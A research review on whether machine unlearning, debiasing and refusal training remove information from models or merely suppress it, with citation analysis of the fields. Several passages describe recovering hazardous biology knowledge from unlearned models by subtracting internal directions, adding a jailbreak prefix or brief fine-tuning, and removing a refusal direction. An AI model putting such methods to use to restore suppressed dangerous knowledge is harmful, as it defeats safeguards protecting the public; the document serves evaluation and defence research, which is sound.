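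*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) expresses the aim of such methods in terms of information. The altered vectors *Z* should contain almost no information about the concept *A* (*I*(*Z*; *A*) ≈ 0) and as much as possible about the original vectors *X* (high *I*(*Z*; *X*)). These aims conflict whenever *A* can be guessed from useful parts of *X*. A program can often guess someone's gender from their job, sports and reading habits, and preventing that guess requires removing some of the information about jobs, sports and books.

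Deleting data is a better-defined task than removing a stereotype, because everyone can agree that the reference is a model retrained without the data, even when that model is too expensive to train. A stereotype has no such reference, because leaving out every sentence that contributed to it would mean leaving out much of what people write about one another.

Dangerous knowledge is somewhere in between. A developer can filter out papers on making viruses more infectious, but Bogen and colleagues observe that the formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry. The missing knowledge can also be rebuilt from related facts. A model that has forgotten who Carl's grandmother is can still work it out if it knows who his mother is and who her mother is. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore selects such supporting facts for unlearning too. This improved the forgetting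 score of all five methods tested by between 0.033 and 0.167, using 236 training examples both with and without the supporting facts. Most methods scored about 0.87 without them. The score for retaining nearby knowledge fell for all five methods.

For a safety researcher, the practical question is how much training, computing power and expertise someone would need to get the ability back. The answer is a matter of degree. A method that made recovery take a thousand times more effort could be a great success for safety, yet fail as data deletion because the deleted records still influenced the weights.

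### Undoing examples and removing a concept

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two problems. "Untraining" undoes the effect of particular training examples *S*, so the result should match a model trained on everything else, *A*(*D*∖*S*). "Unlearning", in their sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour of which *S* is only a sample, so the result should match a model trained without any example of it, *A*(*D*∖*S*ᶠᵘˡˡ).

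A perfectly untrained model may still answer questions about the deleted examples correctly. The reason lies in how much the model's answer depended on having seen each example, which researchers measure with a memorisation score:

mem = *P*(correct after training with the example) − *P*(correct after training without it)

Suppose a company deletes one of thousands of cat photographs from its training data. Models trained with that photograph might label it "cat" 99% of the time and models trained without it 98%, which gives a memorisation score of 0.01. After perfect untraining, the model would still label it "cat" 98% of the time. If someone had mislabelled the photograph "chair", models trained with it might repeat that label 90% of the time and models trained without it hardly ever, so untraining would usually change the answer. An example can also affect a model's answers about other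 examples, so untraining sometimes changes answers outside the forget set too.

A model that still identifies the cat therefore passes the test for untraining but fails the test for unlearning cats. Privacy researchers often use membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model was trained on a particular example. Triantafillou and colleagues consider this the wrong test for dangerous knowledge, because a model could show no trace of the examples in the forget set and still retain knowledge of the rest of the subject. They also cite experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for developers who had found all the bad examples failed badly when developers had found only some.

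Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of unlearning requires a well-defined set of examples to leave out. They acknowledge that some abilities have no such set. A model can learn to detect edges in images, for example, from almost any picture. Gender stereotypes probably have no such set either. Dangerous biology fits the definition better, since O'Brien and colleagues were able to filter most of it out before training. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish cases by how much should be removed, and they leave aside the difference between suppression and removal. That difference applies in both cases, because a developer could merely suppress a single record or a whole concept.

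Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use the words almost the other way round. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained model as the standard. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining. Yoon, Jun and No classify gradient ascent as output suppression, RMU as obscuring internal states, the Harry Potter experiment as knowledge editing, and training a model to say "I don't know" as teaching it to refuse. They treat removing hazardous knowledge as a policy question, because someone has to decide whether "bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also the underlying chemistry.

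Yoon, Jun and No are most concerned about what they call derived capabilities, skills that a model gained from the forget set but can use elsewhere. Their slides, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), give the example of a model that becomes generally better at mathematics by training on worked problems. If a developer later suppresses the model's answers to those problems, the model can still solve new ones, whereas a model retrained without them would lack the skill. In the paper, the training data consists of solutions that another company's model wrote and that the developer had no permission to use. If the model only refused to repeat those solutions, the developer would keep most of the benefit.

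They therefore want unlearning tests to include new problems that require the same skill, as well as attempts to recover the forgotten material. They also want the retrained reference model to be tested in the same way. They observe that a common test about fictional authors originally included a retrained reference model, but several later papers left it out and judged methods by whether they stopped the model from giving the answers.

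If retraining the largest models is too expensive, a researcher could use the best available substitute and say what it is. This might be a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the model was trained on the data to be forgotten. Failing that, the researcher should claim only to have controlled the model's outputs.

Debiasing and refusal training had a different goal from data deletion by either paper's definitions. Information left in the weights always counts against a claim to have deleted data, but it counts against refusal training only if someone claimed that refusals removed the ability, or relied on them as though they had.

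### When suppression is the right aim

Yoon, Jun and No accept that suppression is often enough when a developer only wants to stop a chatbot from giving certain answers. There is some legal precedent for this view. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. They expect that efforts to suppress personal data in a model's outputs would likewise be judged by how hard the data are to extract.

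Removal can even work less well than suppression at preventing an output. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures are people's own photographs of him. A model with no trace of a deleted fact may also invent a false answer. Preventing these outputs takes suppression, which requires some knowledge of what to suppress, just as a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to be able to recognise him.

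The defence is strongest when people can reach a model only through a service that its owner monitors, because the owner can screen requests and replies with separate filters and respond to new jailbreaks. Some researchers now treat lasting suppression as a goal in itself. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) includes experiments on a model whose bad behaviour was not tied to any recognisable feature of the prompt. The researchers had no trigger to train against, so they trained it on 500 general questions paired with safe and helpful answers.

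Publishing the weights removes most of this protection. Others can then fine-tune the suppression away, and, as Bogen and colleagues point out, the owner's filters don't come with the weights, so each new user would have to choose to install their own.

Suppressed material can also return in a monitored service when customers fine-tune the model or the company retrains or compresses it. Earlier experiments showed that harmless fine-tuning or rounding could have this effect, and Ren and colleagues raise the same concern about further safety training after unlearning. A company that relies on suppression therefore needs to test it again after every such change.

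Suppression also fails to resolve some complaints. If a person objects that a company trained on her data without consent, hiding the data from users doesn't undo the training. Filtering didn't suit word embeddings either, because other programs read the vectors directly, without a question or reply to filter.

### What one field could infer from another

A researcher in unlearning or AI safety who read *Lipstick on a Pig* in 2019 could validly have concluded that a good score on the metric a method was designed to lower is no evidence of removal, and that any claim of removal needs a separate test. This conclusion holds whether or not language models resemble word embeddings, because it follows from testing a method on the same metric it was designed to lower.

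The common mechanism would also have justified a weaker expectation, that much of the unwanted material is probably still there if a method makes small changes to a finished model and stops when the stand-in looks good. That would have been a good reason to run the experiment, but not a substitute for it. A safety researcher needs to know how many steps of fine-tuning would restore a chatbot's knowledge of toxins, and this can't be inferred from a classifier's success in recovering gender from debiased vectors. The common mechanism also wouldn't have shown that removal is impossible, since Cao and Yang's subtraction had already achieved it for simple models.

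Remedies carry over between these fields less well than warnings do. LEACE, for instance, offers little protection against someone who has the weights. Fairness researchers could borrow the relearning test from unlearning, and the LEACE experiments already include something similar, since they retrain the profession classifier. But fairness researchers couldn't borrow the retrained reference without first deciding what an unbiased body of text would contain.

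The strongest inference is from unlearning to AI safety, because both fields have used gradient ascent. Golatkar and colleagues' experiments with faces gave safety researchers who applied the same method to hazardous knowledge a specific reason to try relearning before claiming success. But they still couldn't have predicted the result from those experiments, because their models were much larger and had been trained very differently.

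## Did the later researchers know of the earlier results?

Gonen and Goldberg published their result on word embeddings in March 2019, more than four years before Jain and colleagues described the "wrapper" around a language model's old abilities. Later researchers may have rediscovered the problem, unless they had read the earlier paper and were testing for the same problem in a new kind of model.

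An earlier result has the least influence when later researchers only cite it. It has more when they also adopt its test, for example by training a new classifier on supposedly cleaned vectors. It has the most when it changes what researchers claim, so that developers check whether the information they tried to remove is still there before they announce a new method, or promise only what they have tested. One kind of influence doesn't guarantee another, since researchers can learn a test from colleagues without knowing who devised it.

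Almost four years separate the early warnings from the first work on making a full-sized chatbot forget.

| Date | Work | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Subtracted the gender direction from word embeddings |
| August 2018 | Elazar and Goldberg | Recovered authors' race from vectors that had fooled an adversary |
| March 2019 | Gonen and Goldberg | Recovered the gender groups from debiased embeddings |
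| November 2019 | Golatkar and colleagues | Used relearning to expose suppressed knowledge of faces |
| October 2023 | Eldan and Russinovich | Fine-tuned a chatbot to forget Harry Potter |
| November 2023 | Jain and colleagues | Revived abilities that fine-tuning had seemed to delete |
| February 2024 | *Eight Methods* | Found Harry Potter knowledge still in the chatbot |
| September 2024 | Łucki and colleagues | Recovered hazardous knowledge after unlearning |
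| October 2024 | Deeb and Roger | Recovered unlearned facts by retraining on unrelated ones |
| 2026 | Triantafillou and colleagues; Yoon, Jun and No | Called for a narrower use of the word "unlearning" |

### Five reference lists

Reference lists give the most direct evidence of who had read whom. Three papers in the timeline, by Jain and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger, come from AI safety. Two others apply unlearning to social bias. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) corrects image classifiers and small language models, and *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works with models of up to 8 billion weights.

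The table shows which earlier works each of the five cites. A dash means that the work appeared too late.

| Citing paper | Gonen and Goldberg (2019) | Golatkar and colleagues (2019) | Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) | Jain and colleagues (2023) | *Eight Methods* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | No | No | No | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Łucki and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
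| Deeb and Roger | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the five cites Elazar and Goldberg.

Jain and colleagues don't cite the two debiasing results most like their own. Distance between the fields doesn't explain the gaps in their list, because they cite some of the same people. The list includes three papers that Goldberg co-wrote on other subjects, one of which introduced the programming language behind some of their test models. It also includes a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and others on misleading interpretations of BERT, Belinkov's survey of probes, a study of debiasing in software that detects toxic language, and a paper from the 2019 FAT* conference.

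Jain and colleagues also presented their relearning test, "reverse fine-tuning", as their own proposal, although Golatkar and colleagues had already used such a test on networks altered to forget a face. Jain and colleagues justified the test differently, citing research on causal models in which the speed of adaptation indicates what a model has already learned. They named several recent papers with similar procedures, and two other groups that had reached similar conclusions about fine-tuning at about the same time. Of the five papers, theirs looks most like a rediscovery, and it resembles the 2019 unlearning result more closely than the debiasing result.

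Łucki and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg in a single sentence of their review of related work, where they say the debiasing result shows why careful evaluation matters. They say they adapted most of their methods from known jailbreaks, and they did not take their tests from Gonen and Goldberg. When they call obscuring knowledge "a known flaw of safety training", they cite the study of toxic language by Lee, Bai and colleagues.

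At least one safety paper cites the debiasing result, so some safety researchers knew of it. But they cite it as a precedent, and the paper's argument does not depend on the result.

A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of a paper. Researchers leave out papers they know because space is short or the connection seems remote, and reference lists don't record conversations with colleagues. Researchers may also cite a paper without having read it closely. Five hand-picked papers also can't support any percentage for the whole field.

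### Unlearning as a treatment for bias

If later researchers had learned from the earlier results, it should show most clearly in work that combines debiasing with unlearning, because both fields had published warnings by the end of 2019. Chen and colleagues cite Golatkar and colleagues' relearning paper as an example of approximate unlearning. They also cite Ravfogel and colleagues' method, which Gonen and Goldberg helped develop after their own negative result.

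Chen and colleagues first measure how much a model's prediction depends on a protected attribute such as gender:

*B* = average of |*P*(*y* | *x*, *a*) − *P*(*y* | *x*, *a*′)|

Here *y* is the prediction, *a* the person's gender, *a*′ the other gender and *x* everything else about the example. If a classifier gives a photograph of a woman a 90% chance of showing blond hair, and a closely matched photograph of a man 40%, that pair contributes 0.5. The researchers then correct the weights in one calculated step:

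*θ*′ = *θ* + Σ *H*⁻¹[∇*L*(*c*) − ∇*L*(*c*′)]

The sum runs over pairs of examples, *c* and its counterpart *c*′ with the attribute switched. Each ∇*L* is the gradient of the model's error on one example, and *H*, the matrix of the error's second derivatives, sets the size of the step. The first gradient undoes the stereotyped example's effect on the weights, and the second adds the effect of its counterpart.

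They tried this on a classifier of celebrity photographs that had learned to associate blond hair with women. The bias measure fell from 0.42 to 0.07, and accuracy on the group it had classified worst rose from 47.4% to 87.2%. Overall accuracy dropped by only 1.5 points. The correction took 191 seconds, while the competing methods took about 24,000 to 68,000 seconds.

However, Chen and colleagues changed only the classifier's last layer. They froze the layers below, which turn a photograph into a vector, so each photograph has the same vector before and after the correction. The correction therefore cannot change how accurately a probe predicts gender from those vectors.

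That may be acceptable in a finished product that only reports hair colour. If much of the bias arises in the last layer, as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suspect for their systems, correcting it there also makes sense. Chen and colleagues describe their method as removing biases, but a developer could bring the bias back by training a new last layer on the same vectors, much as retraining the profession classifier did in the LEACE experiments.

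The shallow correction also did best in their tests. On a small network that recognises coloured digits, the bias measure was 0.276 when they changed one layer, 0.313 with two and 0.295 with three, and changing one layer was more than a hundred times faster. A developer choosing by bias score and speed would therefore pick the version that leaves the most unwanted information in the network.

For language models, Chen and colleagues compared their method with Ravfogel and colleagues' projections. Ravfogel and colleagues had judged those projections partly by whether a new classifier could still recover gender, a test that showed the projections' limits. Chen and colleagues instead measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its reverse, where 50% would show no preference. For gender in BERT, the figure fell from 60.3% to 57.3% with the projections and to 57.8% with their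 own method.

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of sentence test in 2025, and they also used it to steer the training. Their formula combines three aims:

*L* = 0.4 *L*(forget) + 0.4 *L*(retain) + 0.2 *L*(unrelated)

The forget term applies negative preference optimisation to stereotyped sentences. The retain term trains the model on reversed versions of those sentences, and the last term penalises changes in how it handles unrelated text. Because the first two terms both reduce the model's preference for stereotypes, it can end up with the opposite bias. When the preference fell below 50%, the researchers swapped the two sets of sentences and continued training. They stopped once the scores were close enough to 50%.

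On sentences held back from training, Llama 3 8B's preference for stereotypes fell from 67.7% to 51.7%, with almost no loss in its ability to tell meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. A second collection of sentences gave similar results, with the preference for racial stereotypes falling from 59.1% to 50.3%. But Liu and colleagues used a different saved version of each model for the second collection, so the figures don't show that a single debiased model does well on both. Text the models wrote provides stronger evidence. In one test, the share of the Llama 3 chatbot's continuations about gender that were biased fell by half.

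All these tests examine outputs. Liu and colleagues did not run a probe or a relearning test, although by then both *Eight Methods* and Łucki and colleagues had shown what such tests could find after unlearning. Liu and colleagues came closest when they trained a correction on an ordinary language model and added it to the chatbot built from that model. This reduced the chatbot's preference for stereotypes from 66.0% to 50.8%. They concluded that the bias had become fixed during the original training and that ordinary fine-tuning had not changed it. This agrees with Jain and colleagues, whom they don't cite.

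The transfer also shows that the correction is small. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so anyone with both parts can leave the addition out. It is unknown whether the stereotypes can also be recovered from the combined model, but Łucki and colleagues' method would test this with little compute, by briefly fine-tuning the debiased model on unrelated text and measuring its preferences again.

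Liu and colleagues aim only to make a word equally likely whichever group the sentence mentions. They explain that the model does not have to stop using the word. Suppression could achieve that aim. But they also write that their work "effectively removes social biases", a claim their tests don't support.

### The same projection in attacks on refusal

The mathematics of debiasing turned up in safety research without the debiasing papers. As Łucki and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chatbot's internal states governs whether it refuses. Removing that direction stops the refusals. Łucki and colleagues looked for similar directions in unlearned models. At each layer, they compared the average internal state of the unlearned model with that of the original on hazardous questions, took the difference as a direction *r* of length 1, and subtracted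 it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*

This is the formula Bolukbasi and colleagues used in 2016, with an internal state *h* in place of a word's vector and *r* in place of the gender direction. They tried to remove unwanted material with the subtraction, but here it removes whatever was blocking that material. After RMU, the model answered 29.9% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. With the directions subtracted, it answered 64.7% correctly, about the same as the original model's 64.4%.

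Łucki and colleagues credit this technique to Arditi and colleagues and to a 2023 note by Nora Belrose on differences between averages. Belrose was also lead author on *LEACE*, so she links the method to debiasing. But projecting out a direction is elementary linear algebra, so a shared formula is weak evidence that one group borrowed it from another.

Łucki and colleagues might have found the formula's history useful. They suggest that making a model's states orthogonal to the directions of harmful knowledge is a more promising defence than adding random noise. This resembles the 2016 remedy, whose failure they cite a few pages earlier. The comparison is loose because their example, circuit breaking, trains the weights instead of editing fixed vectors. Still, circuit breaking weakened quickly in O'Brien and colleagues' later experiments.

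### Tests from adversarial machine learning

Researchers in adversarial machine learning try to defeat a model's defences, and they had learned from repeated failures to design each attack around the defence it targets. Łucki and colleagues cite this work as their reason for going beyond standard attacks. One of those colleagues, Florian Tramèr, had led a well-known study of such adaptive attacks in 2020.

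For example, Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of text to add after a question to make a model comply. Earlier tests had found GCG ineffective against RMU. The team reasoned that RMU scrambles the model's internal states once it detects a hazardous topic, so a string placed after the question comes too late. They therefore searched for a string to put before the question that would prevent the detection. With this change, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. Someone who tried only the standard attack would have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

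Deeb and Roger used the same principle to define a good unlearning method. They look for the method *U* that achieves

min over *U* of max over *A* of E[accuracy on *V* of *A*(*U*(*θ*), *T*)]

Here *θ* is the original model's weights, *T* is the set of facts the attacker already has, and *V* is the set the attacker wants. *A* is the attack, and E averages over different ways of splitting the facts. The inner part selects the attack that recovers the most, and the outer part selects the method that lets that attack recover the least. Nobody can try every attack, so a test may underestimate how much an attacker could recover.

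Elazar and Goldberg reached much the same principle in 2018 by testing their network with a fresh classifier. Safety researchers learned it from people and papers in adversarial machine learning, so they didn't need to read Elazar and Goldberg's paper. Łucki and colleagues cite a call for adversarial evaluation of unlearning made as early as 2022.

Deeb and Roger took the relearning test directly from the unlearning literature, citing Golatkar and colleagues among others, and designed their own version to work without a comparison model. At least one researcher also worked in both fields. Shauli Ravfogel, who led the work on repeated projections, co-wrote a 2024 paper on evaluating unlearning. Łucki and colleagues cite that paper, as do Deeb and Roger.

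### Replication within unlearning research

From 2024, researchers kept reporting that unlearned knowledge was still in the model. They mostly cited one another, so their work was mostly replication rather than rediscovery. A replication adds evidence for a known result, perhaps by checking it on a different model or with a stricter test. A rediscovery may add evidence too, but researchers can't build on earlier work they don't know about.

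Łucki and colleagues built on an earlier result about RMU. They wrote that its own developers had reported that fine-tuning the model on the forget set could restore the hazardous knowledge. Because that fine-tuning might have taught the model the material again, they fine-tuned it on just ten passages from the retain set, which contained none of the hazardous material. Accuracy on the biology questions rose to 61.6%, close to the original 64.4%.

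Deeb and Roger published their retraining test within weeks. They ran it on models they had unlearned themselves, then on the RMU developers' released model, which Łucki and colleagues also used, and again recovered most of the lost accuracy. They wrote that their results "further confirm" earlier findings. Łucki and colleagues discuss Deeb and Roger's work as concurrent, along with two other studies from late 2024. One recovered moderate amounts of knowledge using only prompts, and the other found weaknesses of varying severity in eight methods.

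Recovery by rounding also answered the sceptic's objection, because it needs no further training. By 2026, Yoon, Jun and No could cite eight papers in which changes to the prompt or the model brought back supposedly forgotten material. Each replication made it harder to attribute the recovery to a particular test, though the later ones added less new evidence about whether suppression was common.

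### When the lesson changed a claim

Some developers did narrow their claims or test them more rigorously before publishing. Ravfogel and colleagues claimed protection only against linear classifiers. RMU's developers assumed that attackers would have no access to the weights, and published the fine-tuning result that showed why this assumption mattered. In 2025, Jung and colleagues tested their new method for image classifiers against relearning, and Lee, Foote and colleagues did the same for distillation.

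Deeb and Roger recommended that anyone proposing a method state whether it is meant to remove information or only make it harder to reach. If the aim is removal, developers should attack their own method, preferably using knowledge from the model's original training. They should also release the altered models and code so that others can attack them too. Deeb and Roger drew these recommendations partly from a 2019 guide to evaluating defences in adversarial machine learning.

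Yoon, Jun and No report that in 2026, studies of unlearning in language models still usually counted a method as successful when the model failed to give the expected answer. One test collection they review, RWKU, includes many kinds of prompt, some of them adversarial, but has no retrained model for comparison. Another, MUSE, includes a retrained model, which is used to test for privacy leaks. However, its measure of memorised text is based on how many words the model's answer shares with the original, and a lower score counts as better.

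This scoring can rank suppression above removal. A model retrained without a document may still produce some of its words, because a sensible guess often overlaps with the actual text. A model that refuses every question about the document produces almost none of them, so it gets a better score even if it still contains the whole text.

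## Why did the lesson travel so poorly?

Researchers had published the same warning many times by 2026, yet weak tests remained common. Some researchers, apparently including Jain and colleagues in 2023, found the problem without drawing on earlier work. Developers also kept describing suppression as removal, sometimes in papers that cited the warnings. The missing citations and the repeated mistake may need different explanations.

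### Separate communities

If the lesson traveled poorly because the communities rarely met, they should have few joint papers and rarely cite each other. There should also be much less repetition within each community, where people read the same papers.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with researchers in AI ethics, the wider field that includes fairness. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their 114 safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "reward hacking", and their 102 ethics keywords include "gender bias" and "debiasing". They classed each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords it matched, and classed authors by their papers.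 They linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

Of the collaborations counted, 83.1% were within one camp. With two camps of similar size, choosing partners at random would give about 50%. But 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed. The separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) are consistent with 83.1% only if every author in the calculation belonged to one camp or the other. The calculation must therefore have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. If it left them out, the 83.1% covers fewer than half of the authors and excludes the people most likely to carry a result from one camp to the other.

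Roytburg and Miller also say in their summary that just 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. In their detailed results, however, they rank authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the dependence on a few well-connected people has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

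Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which suggests some separation. But they connected a slightly smaller share of pairs within ethics, 15.0%.

Co-authorship is an imperfect guide here, because people often read and cite researchers they have never written with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this, and also that they left out preprints, where safety researchers publish much of their work. They also did not treat privacy as a separate group. "Data privacy" is one of their ethics keywords, and "unlearning" is on neither of their keyword lists. A blog post, *Teaching the FATE Community about Privacy* (Hong, 2023), is slight evidence of a gap between privacy and fairness. Hong, a computer scientist who had worked on privacy for about 20 years, wrote that fairness researchers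 could learn a good deal from privacy's successes and failures, but his examples concern laws, fines and app stores rather than ways of testing a model.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and found work on unlearning in both fields. Their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), had counted unlearning as safety research. Both fields also worked on interpretability, misuse and unreliable benchmarks, so their researchers had good reason to read each other's work. Their abstracts also became more alike over the years, though AI writing tools may be partly responsible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that when groups work side by side without engaging, one may "rediscover" the other's ideas without citing them, but they did not count such cases.

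In 2019, a safety researcher might not have seen that reason. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) described fairness and safety as overlapping fields with little exchange between them. Fairness researchers studied the flaws of systems in use, while safety researchers were mainly concerned with the long-term consequences of much more capable systems. Until safety researchers began altering language models themselves, a paper about "nurse" and "receptionist" would have seemed remote from that concern.

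### Two groups looking inside the same models

A closer parallel comes from research on how language models work internally. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that studied this separately. The older one came from computational linguistics and held its first workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. The newer one, known for "mechanistic interpretability", began in 2020 with a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers about image models, and turned to language in 2021. Many of its members came from outside the field because they feared AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023, the newer group shared most of its results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many computational linguists didn't know it existed.

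The newer group often reinvented the older one's methods. A popular guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state to see how the output changes, but two teams had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Belinkov complained in 2023 that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents. Ravfogel made a similar complaint about other work. Both men had earlier published on the limits of debiasing, so people who knew those results were following the newer group's research and objecting in public.

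*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the other side's reply, that detailed accounts of a model's mechanisms offered deeper insight than the older methods. It also notes that many people now class probing as a mechanistic method, although probing is older than the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely on the field's history and on public complaints, and they don't estimate how often researchers missed earlier work. Still, their account shows that two groups can overlook each other's work even when they study the same models with similar tools.

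Where people published also mattered. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, referred to the main computer vision conference as to any computational linguistics conference. Gonen and Goldberg presented their result at a computational linguistics conference, where many machine-learning researchers would not have seen it.

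This makes separation a good explanation for the missing citations in Jain and colleagues' paper, although they cited other work by some of the same people. But separation can't explain why unlearning researchers, who mostly cited one another, kept finding the same flaw in new methods. It also can't explain why Chen and colleagues, who cited work from both debiasing and unlearning, still claimed removal without testing for it.

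### Different words for the same problem

Fairness researchers wrote about "bias", privacy researchers about "forgetting" and safety researchers about "refusal". A search for one of these words rarely finds papers that use another. If vocabulary was the main obstacle, researchers who shared a term should have learned from each other quickly.

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that nobody has drawn even though all the premises have been published. His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow sharply in the cold. One set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's disease can have abnormally viscous blood. Swanson combined these findings and suggested that fish oil might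 help. He later reported that a trial with 32 patients supported the idea.

*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996), a review of the first ten years of this work, blames specialisation. Scientists cope with the growth of research by dividing into specialties small enough to follow, but the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. Ten specialties form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Swanson and Smalheiser looked for pairs of literatures that were logically related but isolated, meaning that neither cited the other and no third paper cited both together.

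Debiasing and unlearning no longer met that definition by 2023, because Chen and colleagues had cited work from both. Debiasing and safety had stopped meeting it by 2024, when Łucki and colleagues cited Gonen and Goldberg. The debiasing result also differs from the fish oil example, which is a chain of two facts, because it casts doubt on an assumption that other fields were making. It is closer to a "hidden refutation", one of five forms of undiscovered knowledge that Davies listed in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (1989).

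Swanson and Smalheiser's software looked for words that the titles of two literatures had in common. Anyone can make the same comparison by hand with *Lipstick on a Pig*, whose full title includes the words "methods" and "remove". Deeb and Roger's paper doesn't cite it, even though its own title contains both words, while Łucki and colleagues' paper cites it despite sharing only the title word "on". Three papers are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that shared title words determined who found the earlier work.

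The best evidence for the vocabulary explanation is that Jain and colleagues called their test "reverse fine-tuning", while earlier unlearning work used the terms "forgetting" and "relearning". A search for "reverse fine-tuning" would therefore have missed Golatkar and colleagues' work. But unlearning researchers kept repeating the mistake even though they shared a single name, albeit one whose scope they disagreed about.

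Fairness research had itself repeated older work under new names. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in education and hiring tried to define when a test treats groups fairly. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found that several of their definitions were identical to ones used in machine learning decades later. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group:

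*P*(selected | would succeed, group 1) = *P*(selected | would succeed, group 2)

A test that admits 80 of 100 capable applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another fails this condition. Machine-learning researchers introduced the same condition in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". In 1976, two other researchers considered also requiring equal rejection rates among people who would not succeed, a combination that machine-learning researchers call "equalized odds". In 1971, Richard Darlington had already proved a version of the later finding that some definitions of fairness conflict.

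A long gap in time, as well as different vocabulary, hid the work on test fairness. Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness stopped abruptly after a special journal issue in March 1976, partly because nobody could show which definition was right. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject around 2011, when probably few of the original researchers were still working on it and could point out the overlap. By contrast, only four years separated *Lipstick on a Pig* from Jain and colleagues' paper, and the debiasing researchers were still active. The gap in the testing case led machine-learning researchers to duplicate earlier work and also to miss a useful method. Test designers had learned to check each question for bias by comparing people of equal ability from different groups, and Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart in machine learning.

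People who could use a correct idea don't always take it up, even after it is published. Spasser (1997) traced citations of Swanson's work and found that library and information scientists paid it considerable attention, but biomedical researchers seldom cited it and tended to add dismissive remarks when they did.

### How broadly Gonen and Goldberg stated their result

Gonen and Goldberg's title describes a flaw in debiasing, and they didn't claim that every attempt to remove something from a model shares it. A reader working on photographs or chatbots might reasonably have thought the paper was only about gender bias.

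Researchers were also losing interest in word embeddings, which made a warning about them easy to overlook. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that the excitement about analysing single-word vectors was brief, and that by 2019 attention was shifting to models such as BERT.

If the narrow framing had been a major obstacle, a broader statement should have reached more people. Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 advice to check with a separately trained classifier applies to any attribute, yet none of the five later papers whose reference lists appear above cites it. Two of the five cite Golatkar and colleagues, who also put their question about suppression in general terms. But both are about unlearning, so the shared subject explains the citations at least as well as the breadth of the question does. Łucki and colleagues also saw the general point in Gonen and Goldberg's paper, even though its framing was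 narrower.

### Who chooses the test

The team that proposes a new method usually decides how to evaluate it, and a paper is easier to publish when the method does well. If this incentive kept the mistake going, researchers who know the warnings should still use weak tests, and other teams should find most of the failures.

Both are true of the work described so far. Chen and colleagues cited papers that used stronger tests but judged their own method by its outputs. The debiased embeddings, the Harry Potter model and RMU all failed tests that outsiders ran.

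Stricter tests don't remove the problem if developers also choose those tests. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* and in Jung and colleagues' paper, only the researchers' own method passed the stricter tests. These results may well be correct, but one would also expect them if teams tend to publish comparisons that favour their own methods.

RMU's developers and Ravfogel and colleagues are exceptions, because they published the limits of their own methods. None of these papers records why a team left a test out, so there is no direct evidence about motives. A more innocent possibility is that some tests take too much computing power. That could explain why so few people retrain a large language model for comparison, but it doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues ran no probe, since probing a small image classifier takes little computing power.

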